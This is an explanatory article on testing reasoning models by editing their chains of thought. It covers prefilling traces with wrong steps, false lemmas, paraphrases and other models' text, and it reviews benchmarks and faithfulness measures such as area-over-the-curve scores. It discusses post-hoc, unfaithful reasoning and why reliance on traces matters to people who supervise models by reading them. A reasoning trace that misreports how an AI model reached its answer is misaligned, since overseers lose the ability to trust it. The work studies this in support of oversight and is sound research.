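# Editing a language model's reasoning to test it: wrong steps, fabricated lemmas, paraphrases and continuations by another model

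## What it means to edit a model's reasoning

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In recent years developers have trained many such models to write out their working at length before answering. Researchers call these reasoning models and call the working the reasoning trace or the chain of thought. A trace reads much like a person thinking on paper. For example, the model might write an equation, try one approach, write "wait" and return to an earlier step.

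People who study or supervise these models want to know whether they can trust the trace. One way to test this is to stop the model partway, change what it has written, let it continue and check its final answer. Such edits also have practical uses. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) mentions giving a model the reasoning of a stronger one, removing steps that might lead to unsafe output, and compressing traces to save computation.

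### Why a change in the text changes what follows

To produce the next token, a model takes in all the text so far, meaning the question and whatever trace already exists, and computes a probability for every possible continuation. The software draws one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as

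$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is one run of the model and $\oplus$ means appending. Nothing except the text passes from one run to the next. Real systems do store intermediate values to save work, but those values hold nothing that the model could not recompute from the tokens.

Levy and colleagues compare a model writing out its reasoning to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, which is enough time to read the board and add one word. Anything the person needs later has to be on the board. If someone secretly rewrites the board, the person starts every later interval from the altered text.

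The analogy also shows the limits of such a change. The original problem is still on the board, so the person can ignore the rest and start over. Because of how these models work, an edit can affect the answer, but it takes an experiment to find out whether it does.

### Prefilling, and who can do it

Experimenters edit a model's reasoning by prefilling, or placing text in the model's own output so that the model continues as if it had written that text. *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used Hugging Face software library, explains why this works. A chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, in which special markers show whose turn it is. If the experimenter puts text after the marker that opens the model's turn and leaves off the marker that ends it, the model continues the turn from where the text stops.

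A reasoning model's trace often has its own field, and text placed in the answer field closes the reasoning block before generation starts. The experimenter therefore has to prefill the reasoning field, which leaves the block open. No marker in the sequence separates the tokens the model sampled from those the experimenter typed, so the model can use only the text itself to tell them apart.

Editing a model's reasoning requires control over the exact sequence that enters the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, has this control, but customers of the leading proprietary models generally do not. Napa and colleagues, who cover models available in May 2026, list this among their limitations. They suspect that proprietary frontier models would be the best at detecting edits, but the interfaces of those models do not support prefilled reasoning.

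Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tightened its restrictions. In 2025 it let customers prefill Claude's answers, but not in its reasoning mode, "extended thinking". Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software vendor's changelog, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models accept no prefilled assistant messages. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, as of late 2026 customers receive the reasoning as encrypted blocks, and the newest models reject requests in which someone has altered the conversation before such a block. Anthropic wants to stop outsiders from extracting the reasoning and training other models on it.

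One exception is DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, which has a beta option for supplying the start of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek generally publishes its weights anyway, so the option mainly saves researchers from needing their own hardware. Employees of a proprietary developer can also run the tests in-house. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports such tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant, run by a team nearly all of whom were at Anthropic. Still, most published results describe open-weight models, and how far they apply to the strongest closed models is an open question.

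### The procedure

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, illustrate their edits with a small puzzle. Take a two-digit number N and place a 5 in front of it. The resulting three-digit number is 12 less than nine times N. What is N? A 5 in the hundreds place adds 500, so 500 + N = 9N − 12, which gives 8N = 512 and N = 64. A model's trace for this puzzle, much shortened, might run:

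1. I need a two-digit number N. With a 5 in front it is 12 less than nine times N.
2. Putting the 5 in front adds 500, so the new number is 500 + N. Wait, is that right? 23 would become 523, so yes.
3. So 500 + N = 9N − 12.
4. That gives 8N = 512, so N = 64.
5. Check: 9 × 64 is 576, and 576 − 12 is 564. Good.

The experimenter first samples a trace like this one from the model, and normally keeps it only if the answer is right. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes this filtering as standard practice, used to separate the quality of the reasoning from failure at the task. As a side effect, the experimenter tests the model only on problems it can solve, which are the ones where it can most easily start over from the question.

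Next the experimenter splits the trace into steps. Lanham and colleagues split by sentence; von Recum and colleagues split wherever the model left a blank line, which gives steps closer to a paragraph. One of the boundaries becomes the insertion point, the place where the edit falls. Studies state it as a fraction of the original trace's length. In von Recum and colleagues' version, for a trace with steps $R_1$ to $R_n$, the end of step $i$ lies at

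$$t_i = \frac{|R_1| + \dots + |R_i|}{|R_1| + \dots + |R_n|}$$

where $|R_j|$ is the number of characters in step $j$. A cut after step 2 of the puzzle trace falls at about 0.66, because the two wordiest steps come first, even though three of the five steps are still to come. An insertion point of 0.5 therefore does not mean that the model is halfway through the mathematics.

Experimenters then make the edit, a deliberate change at that point. They need thousands of edits, so they usually instruct a second language model to write them. They also delete everything after the edit. If steps 3 to 5 stayed, the model being tested could copy 64 from them regardless of the edit.

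The experimenter prefills the question, the kept steps and the edit, and lets the model continue to an answer. One run is not enough, because tokens are sampled at random and the same prefix can lead to different answers. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single trace is an inadequate basis for any causal claim, and in their main experiments sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Von Recum and colleagues sampled eight per edited trace. For a problem that a model gets right 90% of the time, the standard error on the success rate measured from $n$ continuations is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / n}$, or about 11 percentage points with eight continuations and 3 with a hundred. Eight is enough for an average over hundreds of problems, but too few for a reliable estimate on any one of them.

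The last ingredient is a control, the unedited restart: the experimenter cuts the trace at the same point and resumes it with no edit. The effect of the edit is then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{unedited restart}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{edit})$$

Suppose that a model reaches the right answer, 64, in 80 of 100 continuations after an edit, and in 83 of 100 when restarted from the same point without the edit. The measured drop is 3 points, not the 20 you would get by assuming that the unedited model always succeeds. Such a gap can easily arise because the experimenter kept the original trace for its right answer, and a model that is right about four times out of five will sometimes go wrong from the same point even without an edit.

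Macar and colleagues compare the outcomes of continuations that keep a given sentence with the outcomes when the model restarts just before that sentence and writes something with a different meaning instead. They quantify the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This is finer than a success rate, which only separates right answers from wrong ones, because it also detects shifts among several possible outcomes.

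### Four kinds of edit

The text that the experimenter inserts determines what the test measures. A wrong step introduces a local error, while a fabricated lemma introduces a false general claim (a lemma is a minor result used to prove or compute something else). A paraphrase is meant to change only the wording and keep the meaning. A continuation by another model is also meant to be correct, and changes only who wrote the text. The examples all assume a cut after step 2 of the puzzle trace.

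| Edit | What it changes | What it keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | The truth of one statement about this problem | The earlier steps, and the look of an ordinary next step | "So 500 + N = 9N + 12." |
| Fabricated lemma | The truth of a general claim that the model may go on to apply | The earlier steps, including everything they state about this problem | "I remember that nine times any two-digit number is ten times that number minus 10." |
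| Paraphrase | The wording | The meaning and the order of the steps | "Let N be the two-digit number. Preceded by a 5, it equals 12 less than 9N. The 5 contributes 500, giving 500 + N; for instance, 23 becomes 523." |
| Continuation by another model | The author | The truth, provided that the other model gets it right | "I need to set 500 + N equal to 12 less than nine times N, so 500 + N = 9N − 12." |

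The wrong step in the table is a sign error. A model that continues from it gets 8N = 488 and N = 61, which is a plausible two-digit answer. The error shows only when the model checks the result and finds that 561 is 12 more than 549, when it should be 12 less. The lemma is a distorted version of a real shortcut for multiplying by nine, which is to multiply by ten and subtract the number itself. The lemma subtracts 10 instead, which is correct only for N = 10. A model that applies it to the puzzle gets 500 + N = 10N − 10 − 12, and so N = 58.

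An inserted error is easier to score when it leads to a specific wrong answer, as this one does. An answer of 61 after the wrong step is good evidence that the model used the step, whereas an answer of 70 suggests a different mistake. A fabricated lemma is harder to score because it can cause an error only if the model uses it, and this puzzle is easy to solve without any shortcut for multiplying by nine.

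The edits also differ in how much text they change. A paraphrase typically rewrites everything up to the insertion point, while a wrong step, a lemma or another model's continuation typically takes up a single step at the end. The "keeps" column lists what the experimenter intends to preserve, but an edit doesn't always preserve it. The paraphrase in the table keeps every fact in steps 1 and 2 but drops the "Wait, is that right?", so it changes more than vocabulary.

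### Ignored or repaired?

Reliance and faithfulness are easy to confuse when interpreting the results. *Reliance* is how much a model's answer depends on what its trace says. *Faithfulness* is how well the trace reports the process that produced the answer. Edits measure reliance, which is evidence about faithfulness because a trace that doesn't affect the answer can hardly be the reasoning that produced it. But an answer can also depend on a trace that misreports how the model reached it.

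Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, a sequence that turns up in counting problems), each from the ones before it. The program adds 10 to every number it writes down and subtracts 10 from every number it reads back, so its written record is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Changing any entry before the last will very likely change the final answer, so reliance on the record is about as high as it can be. Yet anyone who reads the record as a list of Catalan numbers will be wrong about every line. Even if language models do nothing this tidy, the example shows that an edit can reveal that the text affects the answer without showing that the model interprets the text as we do.

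A changed answer is easier to interpret than an unchanged one. If the model answers 61 after the wrong step and 64 after an unedited restart, it was using its trace. Lanham and colleagues interpret their own test this way, but more cautiously, saying that a model whose answer changes is "likely not ignoring" its reasoning.

An unchanged answer is much harder to interpret. Suppose the model still answers 64 after reading the false step "So 500 + N = 9N + 12". It may have ignored the trace and worked out the answer from the question alone, in which case its reliance on the trace is low. Or it may have used the trace closely and answered correctly because it changed the plus sign to the minus sign that "less than" calls for. Researchers call both cases *recovery*, which means only that the model reached the correct answer after an edit that could have prevented it.

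Studies differ in how they interpret an answer that stays the same after the reasoning is edited. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), in its account of tests of this type, treats an unchanged answer as a sign that the altered steps were probably not part of the causal path, and so as a hint of unfaithfulness. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) inserts a false answer at the start, middle or end of the trace and counts an unchanged answer as *fidelity*, meaning stability in the face of misleading text. Both readings are reasonable for their purposes, but anyone who compares scores across papers has to check whether an unchanged answer raises or lowers the score.

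*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) alters the model's weights, not the trace, but it lists two further possible explanations for an answer that stays the same after an intervention. The model may have had several valid routes to the answer, so that losing one made little difference, or the intervention may have missed its target. The first explanation also applies to edited traces. The puzzle can be solved by algebra or by trying numbers, so a model could abandon a spoiled equation for trial and error without identifying the mistake.

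The obvious remedy is to read what the model writes after the edit. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a language model to sort continuations by whether the tested model explicitly corrected the misleading element or continued as though it had never appeared. This separates the clear cases. For example, a model that continues with "Wait, it says less than, so that should be a minus" is unlikely to be ignoring the trace.

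A continuation that doesn't mention the error is less informative. If the model goes on with "That gives 8N = 512", it may never have used the false step, or it may have corrected the sign without writing the correction down, since a model can do a fair amount of computation between tokens. Treating the lack of a written correction as proof that the model made none assumes that the trace reports everything relevant, which is what the experiment is meant to test.

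## One benchmark, seven edits

At ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, von Recum and colleagues presented a benchmark that applies all four kinds of edit and three kinds of irrelevant text to the same traces, for seven edits in total. The models, problems and scoring stay the same throughout, so the edits are directly comparable, which is hard to achieve across separate studies. However, the benchmark has no unedited restart, which limits how much of the damage anyone can attribute to the edits themselves.

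### Models, problems and edits

The nine models are open-weight and range from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Five are distillations of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model: DeepSeek took smaller models, four from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, and trained them to imitate R1's traces. The others are Llama-Nemotron-8B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B. (The text of the paper names Phi-4-reasoning where the results tables have the 32B distillation.)

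The benchmark includes 600 mathematics problems from a pool of 150,581 competition problems. Each has a numerical answer and was solved by DeepSeek-R1 and by all nine tested models. At most 20 problems share any one answer, because the 20 most common answers accounted for 53% of the total and a model could otherwise do well by guessing. The benchmark also excludes the longest 2% of traces and any trace that never closed its reasoning block. The same requirement that every model had solved the problem left 231 science problems and 326 logic problems.

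This filter probably makes the benchmark easy for the larger models, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved every problem in it. Part of the larger models' advantage may therefore come from the choice of problems.

The previous section gave the formula for $t_i$, the fraction of the trace's characters that lie before the end of step $i$. Von Recum and colleagues aimed for five insertion points and, for each target $t$, cut at the end of the nearest step:

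$$k = \arg\min_i |t_i - t|, \qquad t \in \{0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9\}$$

In the five-step trace for the two-digit puzzle, the targets 0.1 and 0.3 both fall at the end of step 1, because that step takes up 27% of the text. The target 0.9 falls at the end of step 4, where the answer, N = 64, has already appeared. Real traces have many more steps, so the targets rarely coincide, but a late cut can still come after the answer.

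Three of the seven edits insert text unrelated to the problem. One scatters random characters through the last kept step until they make up a third of it. Another replaces that step with a paragraph from Wikipedia, such as one about slavery and the US Constitution. The third replaces it with the opening of a trace on another subject, such as a sentence that begins "Okay, so I need to" and goes on to discuss bias in machine learning. The authors class the random characters and the Wikipedia paragraph as neutral noise, and the unrelated opening as adversarial.

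None of these insertions contains a false claim about the problem. A model should ignore them, so a correct answer afterwards isn't evidence that it ignores its own reasoning. A wrong answer suggests that the model lost track of the task or needed the step that the insertion damaged or replaced.

Seven edits at five insertion points give 35 edited traces per problem. Sampling eight continuations of each, for nine models and 1,157 problems, gives about 2.9 million continuations. If $K$ of the eight reach the correct answer, the authors call the model at-least-once robust on that edited trace when $K \ge 1$, majority robust when $K \ge 5$, and all-robust when $K = 8$. They mainly report majority robustness, which is less sensitive to an occasional unlucky sample.

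Majority robustness also hides moderate losses. Suppose that each continuation succeeds independently with probability $p$. Then

$$P(K \ge 5) = \sum_{j=5}^{8} \binom{8}{j} p^j (1-p)^{8-j}$$

For $p = 0.9$ this is 99.5%, so a model could fail one time in ten on every problem and still look almost perfect. For $p = 0.8$ it is 94%. Under the much stricter all-robust criterion, the figures are 43% for $p = 0.9$ and 17% for $p = 0.8$.

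### How often the models recovered

Most models recovered from most edits almost every time, as measured by majority robustness. The appendix gives a mean and standard deviation for every combination of model, edit and insertion point. In logic, the smallest standard deviations correspond to one or two failures among 2,608 continuations (326 problems times eight), so the means must be success rates for single continuations rather than whole problems. The table gives these rates for mathematics, in percent, with the cut at 0.1. The last two rows are averages over the nine models.

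| Model | Correct added step | Paraphrase | Wrong step | False fact | Wikipedia text | Random characters | Unrelated opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 82.9 | 73.0 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 86.3 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 93.2 | 89.0 | 94.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3 | 77.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.5 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3 | 80.4 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 87.7 | 84.0 |
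| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0 | 81.3 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 91.9 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8 | 83.2 | 97.5 | 98.6 | 94.4 | 98.3 | 94.1 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 93.2 | 99.6 | 48.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 84.7 | 98.5 | 96.6 |
| Average, cut at 0.1 | 96.0 | 86.5 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 90.7 | 93.0 | 86.2 |
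| Average, cut at 0.9 | 98.5 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 92.3 | 96.7 | 93.5 |

False statements reduced the models' success in mathematics very little. When the reasoning was cut early, the models succeeded 95.3% of the time after a wrong step and 96.0% of the time after a correct step written by the same outside model. They did as well after a false fact as after the correct step.

The 1.5B model is clearly the weakest. In logic, with the cut at 0.1, it succeeded in 57% of continuations after a wrong step and 65% after a correct one, which suggests that most of its failures have little to do with the error.

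Von Recum and colleagues report that earlier edits do more damage, and the averages for most edits fit this. For example, the 1.5B model's success rate in mathematics rises from 82% to 93% as the wrong step moves from 0.1 to 0.9 of the way through the reasoning. But it also rises from 85% to 96% when the added step is correct. Whatever the experimenter inserts, a late cut leaves the model with most of a successful solution and less to get wrong. QwQ-32B is an exception. After an inserted Wikipedia paragraph, its success rate falls from 85% with an early cut to 77% with a late one.

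Paraphrase does the most consistent damage in mathematics. At 0.1, it is the worst of the seven edits for five of the nine models. The five distillations and Nemotron fall to between 78% and 86%, while QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B lose almost nothing. The unrelated opening has about the same average as paraphrase, mainly because EXAONE-Deep-32B falls to 49%. That result is hard to reconcile with a general claim of near-perfect recovery.

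The ranking is less clear in science and logic. The paper's discussion of these subjects describes neutral insertions as the most damaging edits, but in its appendix an early paraphrase has the lowest average in science, at 77%, compared with 86% for a Wikipedia paragraph and 87% for random characters. In logic, the unrelated opening has the lowest average, at 75%. The 1.5B model does best in logic after a paraphrase, reaching 73% with the cut at 0.1, compared with 65% after a correct added step. This may be because the much larger model that writes the paraphrases also tidies up the small model's reasoning, but the experiment does not test this.

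A paraphrase rewrites the whole kept trace, while the other six edits each change only one step, so we can't tell from this comparison whether new wording does more harm than a false statement or whether changing every step does more harm than changing one. Paraphrasing only the last step would help separate these explanations. The amount of rewriting alone doesn't explain the damage, since paraphrasing the first tenth of a trace does more harm than paraphrasing the first nine-tenths.

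### The missing unedited restart

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports an unedited restart. A model that has solved a problem once can still fail after such a restart, so von Recum and colleagues are wrong to argue that testing only problems which every model solved ensures that "observed errors arise only from interventions".

In the science results, the 32B distillation succeeds between 89.6% and 92.6% of the time for each of the six edits other than paraphrase, at all five insertion points. Correct steps, wrong steps and random characters all give roughly the same result, and so do early and late cuts. The simplest explanation is that the model gets about 8% of these continuations wrong even without an edit. If an unedited restart also succeeded 92% of the time, the measured effect of all six edits would be close to zero.

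The best available substitute is the correct added step. It has the same cut, restart and outside author as the wrong step, so comparing the two comes closer to isolating the effect of the error. But a correct step can help the model by doing some of its work, so it isn't a neutral baseline. It also can't show what the cut and the restart do on their own.

### Longer and shorter traces

When success rates are close to 100%, trace length is a useful second measure. The authors removed the inserted text from each finished trace and compared the remaining length with that of the original trace for the same model and problem. The table shows the average percentage change.

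| Model | Correct added step | Paraphrase | Wrong step | False fact | Wikipedia text | Random characters | Unrelated opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +14 | −37 | +32 | +66 | +665 | +111 | +146 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0 | −60 | +9 | +15 | +124 | +34 | +21 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +5 | −61 | +20 | +21 | +57 | +18 | +32 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | +9 | +238 | +18 | +21 | +158 | +78 | +74 |
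| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1 | −62 | +10 | +15 | +54 | +6 | +22 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +404 | +331 | +390 | +392 | +625 | +502 | +441 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +5 | −35 | +14 | +20 | +159 | +10 | +30 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | +6 | −22 | +9 | +11 | +53 | +7 | +61 |
| QwQ-32B | +8 | −44 | +16 | +18 | +167 | +6 | +35 |

Every model except Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote more after a wrong step than after a correct one. On average, those eight models' traces grew by 6% after a correct step, 16% after a wrong step and 23% after a false fact. Because the answers hardly changed, the extra length is modest evidence that the models reacted to the false text instead of ignoring it. Part of the gap could come from the work that a correct step saves. Wikipedia text usually added the most length, and it added at least 53% for every model.

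Phi-4-reasoning-plus, by contrast, produces traces 4.3 to 7.2 times as long as the originals after every edit, and five times as long after a correct added step. A single correct step is unlikely to cause that much extra length, so the most likely cause is the restart itself.

Differences in procedure may explain some of the growth. The original traces were generated with each model's recommended settings, but all continuations were sampled at a temperature of 0.6 (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). Any model with a different recommended temperature therefore changed temperature when it continued from the edit. The longest original traces and those that never finished were also removed, but the paper mentions no such filter for the continuations. An unedited restart, sampled and filtered in the same way as the edited runs, would show how much of the growth these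 differences explain.

One such model can distort a pooled average. In the pooled figures for each insertion point, a correct added step appears to lengthen traces by 35% to 60%, but nearly all of that increase comes from Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Paraphrase also appears to lengthen traces at every insertion point, but only because the increases for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Nemotron outweigh the decreases for the other seven models.

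Von Recum and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing lowers accuracy because the models question themselves less and stop too early. That fits the five distillations, which write shorter traces and make more mistakes, but not Nemotron, whose traces more than triple in length while its accuracy falls. A shorter trace also isn't always worse, since QwQ-32B cuts its traces by 44% after a paraphrase and still succeeds about 99% of the time in mathematics.

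### Doubt expressions

Models often wrote something like "Wait, no" straight after an edit. A language model classified each of the 20 sentences after the insertion point as a doubt expression if it indicated that the earlier reasoning contained an error or irrelevant information. In runs of 20 sentences from random positions in unedited traces, it classified 15.3% of sentences as doubt expressions.

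The fraction rose after every edit except paraphrase, which lowered it to 0.076. It rose least after an added correct step and most after irrelevant or false text, then returned to the baseline within about five sentences. The larger models reacted more consistently than the smaller ones.

A model can express doubt without having found an error. When the outside model added a correct step to the two-digit puzzle, the 14B distillation responded with "Wait, actually, that's correct", tried 23 as an example and carried on. It may have been reacting to an unfamiliar style, or it may check its work often. The baseline does not distinguish between these possibilities, because it comes from random positions in uninterrupted traces. A better comparison would be the first 20 sentences after an unedited restart.

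The level of the baseline is also uncertain. Von Recum and colleagues tested their classifier on 400 sentences, half of them doubtful, and compared its labels with the majority view of four human annotators. It caught 99.5% of the doubtful sentences but also flagged 12% of the ordinary ones. At that rate, false alarms would make up about three-quarters of the 0.153 baseline. The false-alarm rate must vary with the text, though, because the classifier flagged fewer than 8% of all sentences after a paraphrase.

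The classifier flagged some sentences that plainly express no doubt. In a sample of 100,000 flagged sentences grouped by similarity, the largest group consisted of blunt rejections such as "Wait, no", and the next largest of attempts to refocus. But the ten largest groups also included routine calculations with function values and greatest common divisors. The rise in measured doubt after an edit is more trustworthy than the absolute level, as long as the classifier makes similar mistakes before and after the edit.

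Doubt was slightly more common in continuations that reached the correct answer. The authors conclude that doubt supports recovery but is not enough on its own. But the evidence is a correlation, and doubt may not be the cause. A model that understands a problem well could be more likely both to question a bad step and to get the answer right.

### Adding "Wait"

The authors also tested doubt more directly. They added the word "Wait" after each edit in the logic problems, let the model continue and measured the change in majority robustness. If doubt helps models recover, prompting it should raise the score.

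"Wait" helped most after the unrelated opening. With a cut at 0.1, it raised majority robustness by 20.5 percentage points, averaged over the models, compared with 3.2 points after Wikipedia text, 3.0 after a paraphrase and 2.2 after random characters. At every insertion point, it added less than one point after a wrong step and at most about one point after a false fact. With an early cut, EXAONE-Deep-32B, which the unrelated opening had disrupted most, gained 10.9 points across all edits, while QwQ-32B gained 0.3.

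The clearest benefit of "Wait" is that it brings a model back from the wrong subject. For false statements, the test gives little direct support to the paper's claim that doubt is a central mechanism for recovery. It doesn't refute the claim either, because most models already recovered from false steps in logic, which left little room for improvement, and they often wrote "wait" on their own. A more informative experiment, which the paper doesn't report, would be to stop the model from writing expressions of doubt after a wrong step and see whether it fails more often.

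### Who wrote the edits, and whether they were wrong

Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct wrote all of the correct steps, wrong steps, false facts and paraphrases. It is not a reasoning model, so its style may stand out in a reasoning trace. *steering models by editing their chain of thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a model might ignore inserted text, or backtrack from it, because the text is clearly not its own. Some of the recovery in the benchmark could therefore be a response to Qwen's style, but we can't tell how much without a second writer for comparison.

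Using Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct to write the edits may also favour some of the tested models over others. Four of the nine are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained, and QwQ-32B comes from the Qwen team. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct also served as the doubt classifier, though at least that part of its work was checked against human judgement.

They also had GPT-5.1 check 100 sampled paraphrases in each subject. It judged 93 equivalent to the originals in mathematics, 98 in science and 92 in logic. They report no comparable check on the wrong steps or false facts. They instructed Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct to write a step that sounded plausible but was wrong, and their analysis relies on it having done so.

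It did not always do so. In the paper's example of a wrong step, written for the two-digit puzzle, placing a 5 in front gives 500 plus the original number, which is 12 less than nine times that number. This correctly restates the problem, so a model that continues from it has nothing to repair. Nobody has reported how common such cases are. If half of the "wrong" steps were true, and the true ones did no harm, a genuine error would do twice the measured damage. For early cuts in mathematics, that would raise the gap between a correct and a wrong step from about 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

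## Wrong steps as a test of reliance

Von Recum and colleagues inserted wrong steps to see whether models still reach the right answer. Researchers first used wrong steps to find out whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning at all. In that earlier test, a changed answer is reassuring because it suggests that the model was using what it had written.

Whether a model relies on its trace matters to anyone who hopes to supervise the model by reading that trace. Jia and Mu (2026) argue in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that checking a trace is informative only if the trace influences the answer.

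### The adding-mistakes test

Lanham and colleagues ran their test in 2023 on a 175-billion-parameter assistant. It was not a reasoning model in today's sense, and it wrote four sentences on average when told to think step by step. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from school science to algebra word problems, and sampled 100 traces per question.

For each trace, the researchers had a second model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake. They gave it three examples, one of which changes "done voluntarily" to "legally required" in a definition of pro bono work. The assistant then continued from the mistake, and the researchers compared its answer with the one from the original trace. They recorded whether the answer changed, whereas von Recum and colleagues recorded whether it was right.

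In one example, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The question asks what share of the whole population owns at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%. After the edit changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The 6% result shows that it used the false figure.

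Lanham and colleagues give this as an example of the model choosing the option closest to its result, but its result of 6% is slightly closer to 7.2% than to 4.67%. If the model had chosen the closest option, it would have returned to its original answer, and the test would have recorded no effect. Multiple-choice questions can therefore hide reliance, and so can failed edits. The researchers estimate that at least 80% of the generated mistakes were plausible, so up to a fifth of the edits may not have worked as intended.

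### The area-over-the-curve score

A mistake early in a trace can affect more of what follows than a late one. Lanham and colleagues therefore plotted the share of unchanged answers against the fraction of the trace that came before the mistake, and used the area above this curve as their score. Let $s_n(x)$ be the share of answers that stay the same when the mistake comes after a fraction $x$ of an $n$-sentence trace, and let $w_n$ be the share of traces with $n$ sentences. The area over the curve is then

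$$\text{AOC} = \sum_n w_n \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - s_n(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

A score of 0 means mistakes never change the answer, and a score of 1 means they always do. In between, the score is roughly the share of answers that change, averaged over the possible positions of the mistake.

Suppose that the answers to some four-sentence traces stay the same 50% of the time after a mistake in the first sentence, 60% after one in the second, 80% after one in the third and 90% after one in the fourth. These mistakes fall at $x$ = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. At $x$ = 1 the whole trace is intact, so every answer stays the same. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, approximate a similar area with trapezoids. Here that gives

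$$0.25 \times \left(\tfrac{0.5}{2} + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + \tfrac{0}{2}\right) \approx 0.24$$

If these traces made up 60% of the total, and five-sentence traces with an area of 0.34 made up the rest, the overall score would be 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.34 = 0.28.

This score misses any mistake that makes the model less sure of its answer without changing the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a graded version that measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. A drop from 0.95 to 0.60 would count as 0.35, even though the original answer would still be the most likely one.

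### Post-hoc reasoning

The test was meant to detect *post-hoc* reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is settled. Lanham and colleagues also looked for it by truncation, cutting the trace off after each sentence in turn and asking for the answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence out of five as after all five, the other four probably made no difference. They scored truncation with the same area-over-the-curve measure.

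| Task | Score, truncation | Score, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 | 4.4 |
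| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 | 0.8 |

Mistakes changed about half of the answers on AQuA but only about 7% on ARC Easy. The two tests rank the tasks almost identically.

Lanham and colleagues found little sign that the model relies on its reasoning most where reasoning helps most. LogiQA has the second-highest mistakes score but gained only one point from reasoning. HellaSwag lost almost five points, yet its mistakes score is higher than those of five other tasks. Across all eight tasks in the table, the correlation between the mistakes score and the gain is 0.69, but it falls to −0.18 when AQuA is excluded.

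Accuracy without reasoning predicts the mistakes score much better, with a correlation of −0.95. The better the model did with no trace, the less a mistake in the trace affected it.

The mistakes may not have caused some of the changed answers. The assistant rewrote the rest of each trace at a temperature of 0.8, which adds randomness, and the experiment didn't also restart it from unedited traces to measure how often its answer would have changed anyway. Random variation could account for much of the 0.52 on AQuA, where the assistant was right only 43% of the time. Truncation avoids this problem because the assistant writes no new reasoning after the cut, so the truncation score of 0.44 on AQuA is better evidence that the answers there depended on the text.

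A low score doesn't prove that a trace is unfaithful. Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and claim only that there is less reason to trust it.

Reasoning models also tend to settle on an answer before they stop writing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely each answer was at the end of every step. The models typically moved from changeable guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the end of the trace. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. A wrong step's position relative to this point probably matters a great deal. If the wrong step comes afterwards, an unchanged answer may be poor evidence of whether the model relied on the earlier steps.

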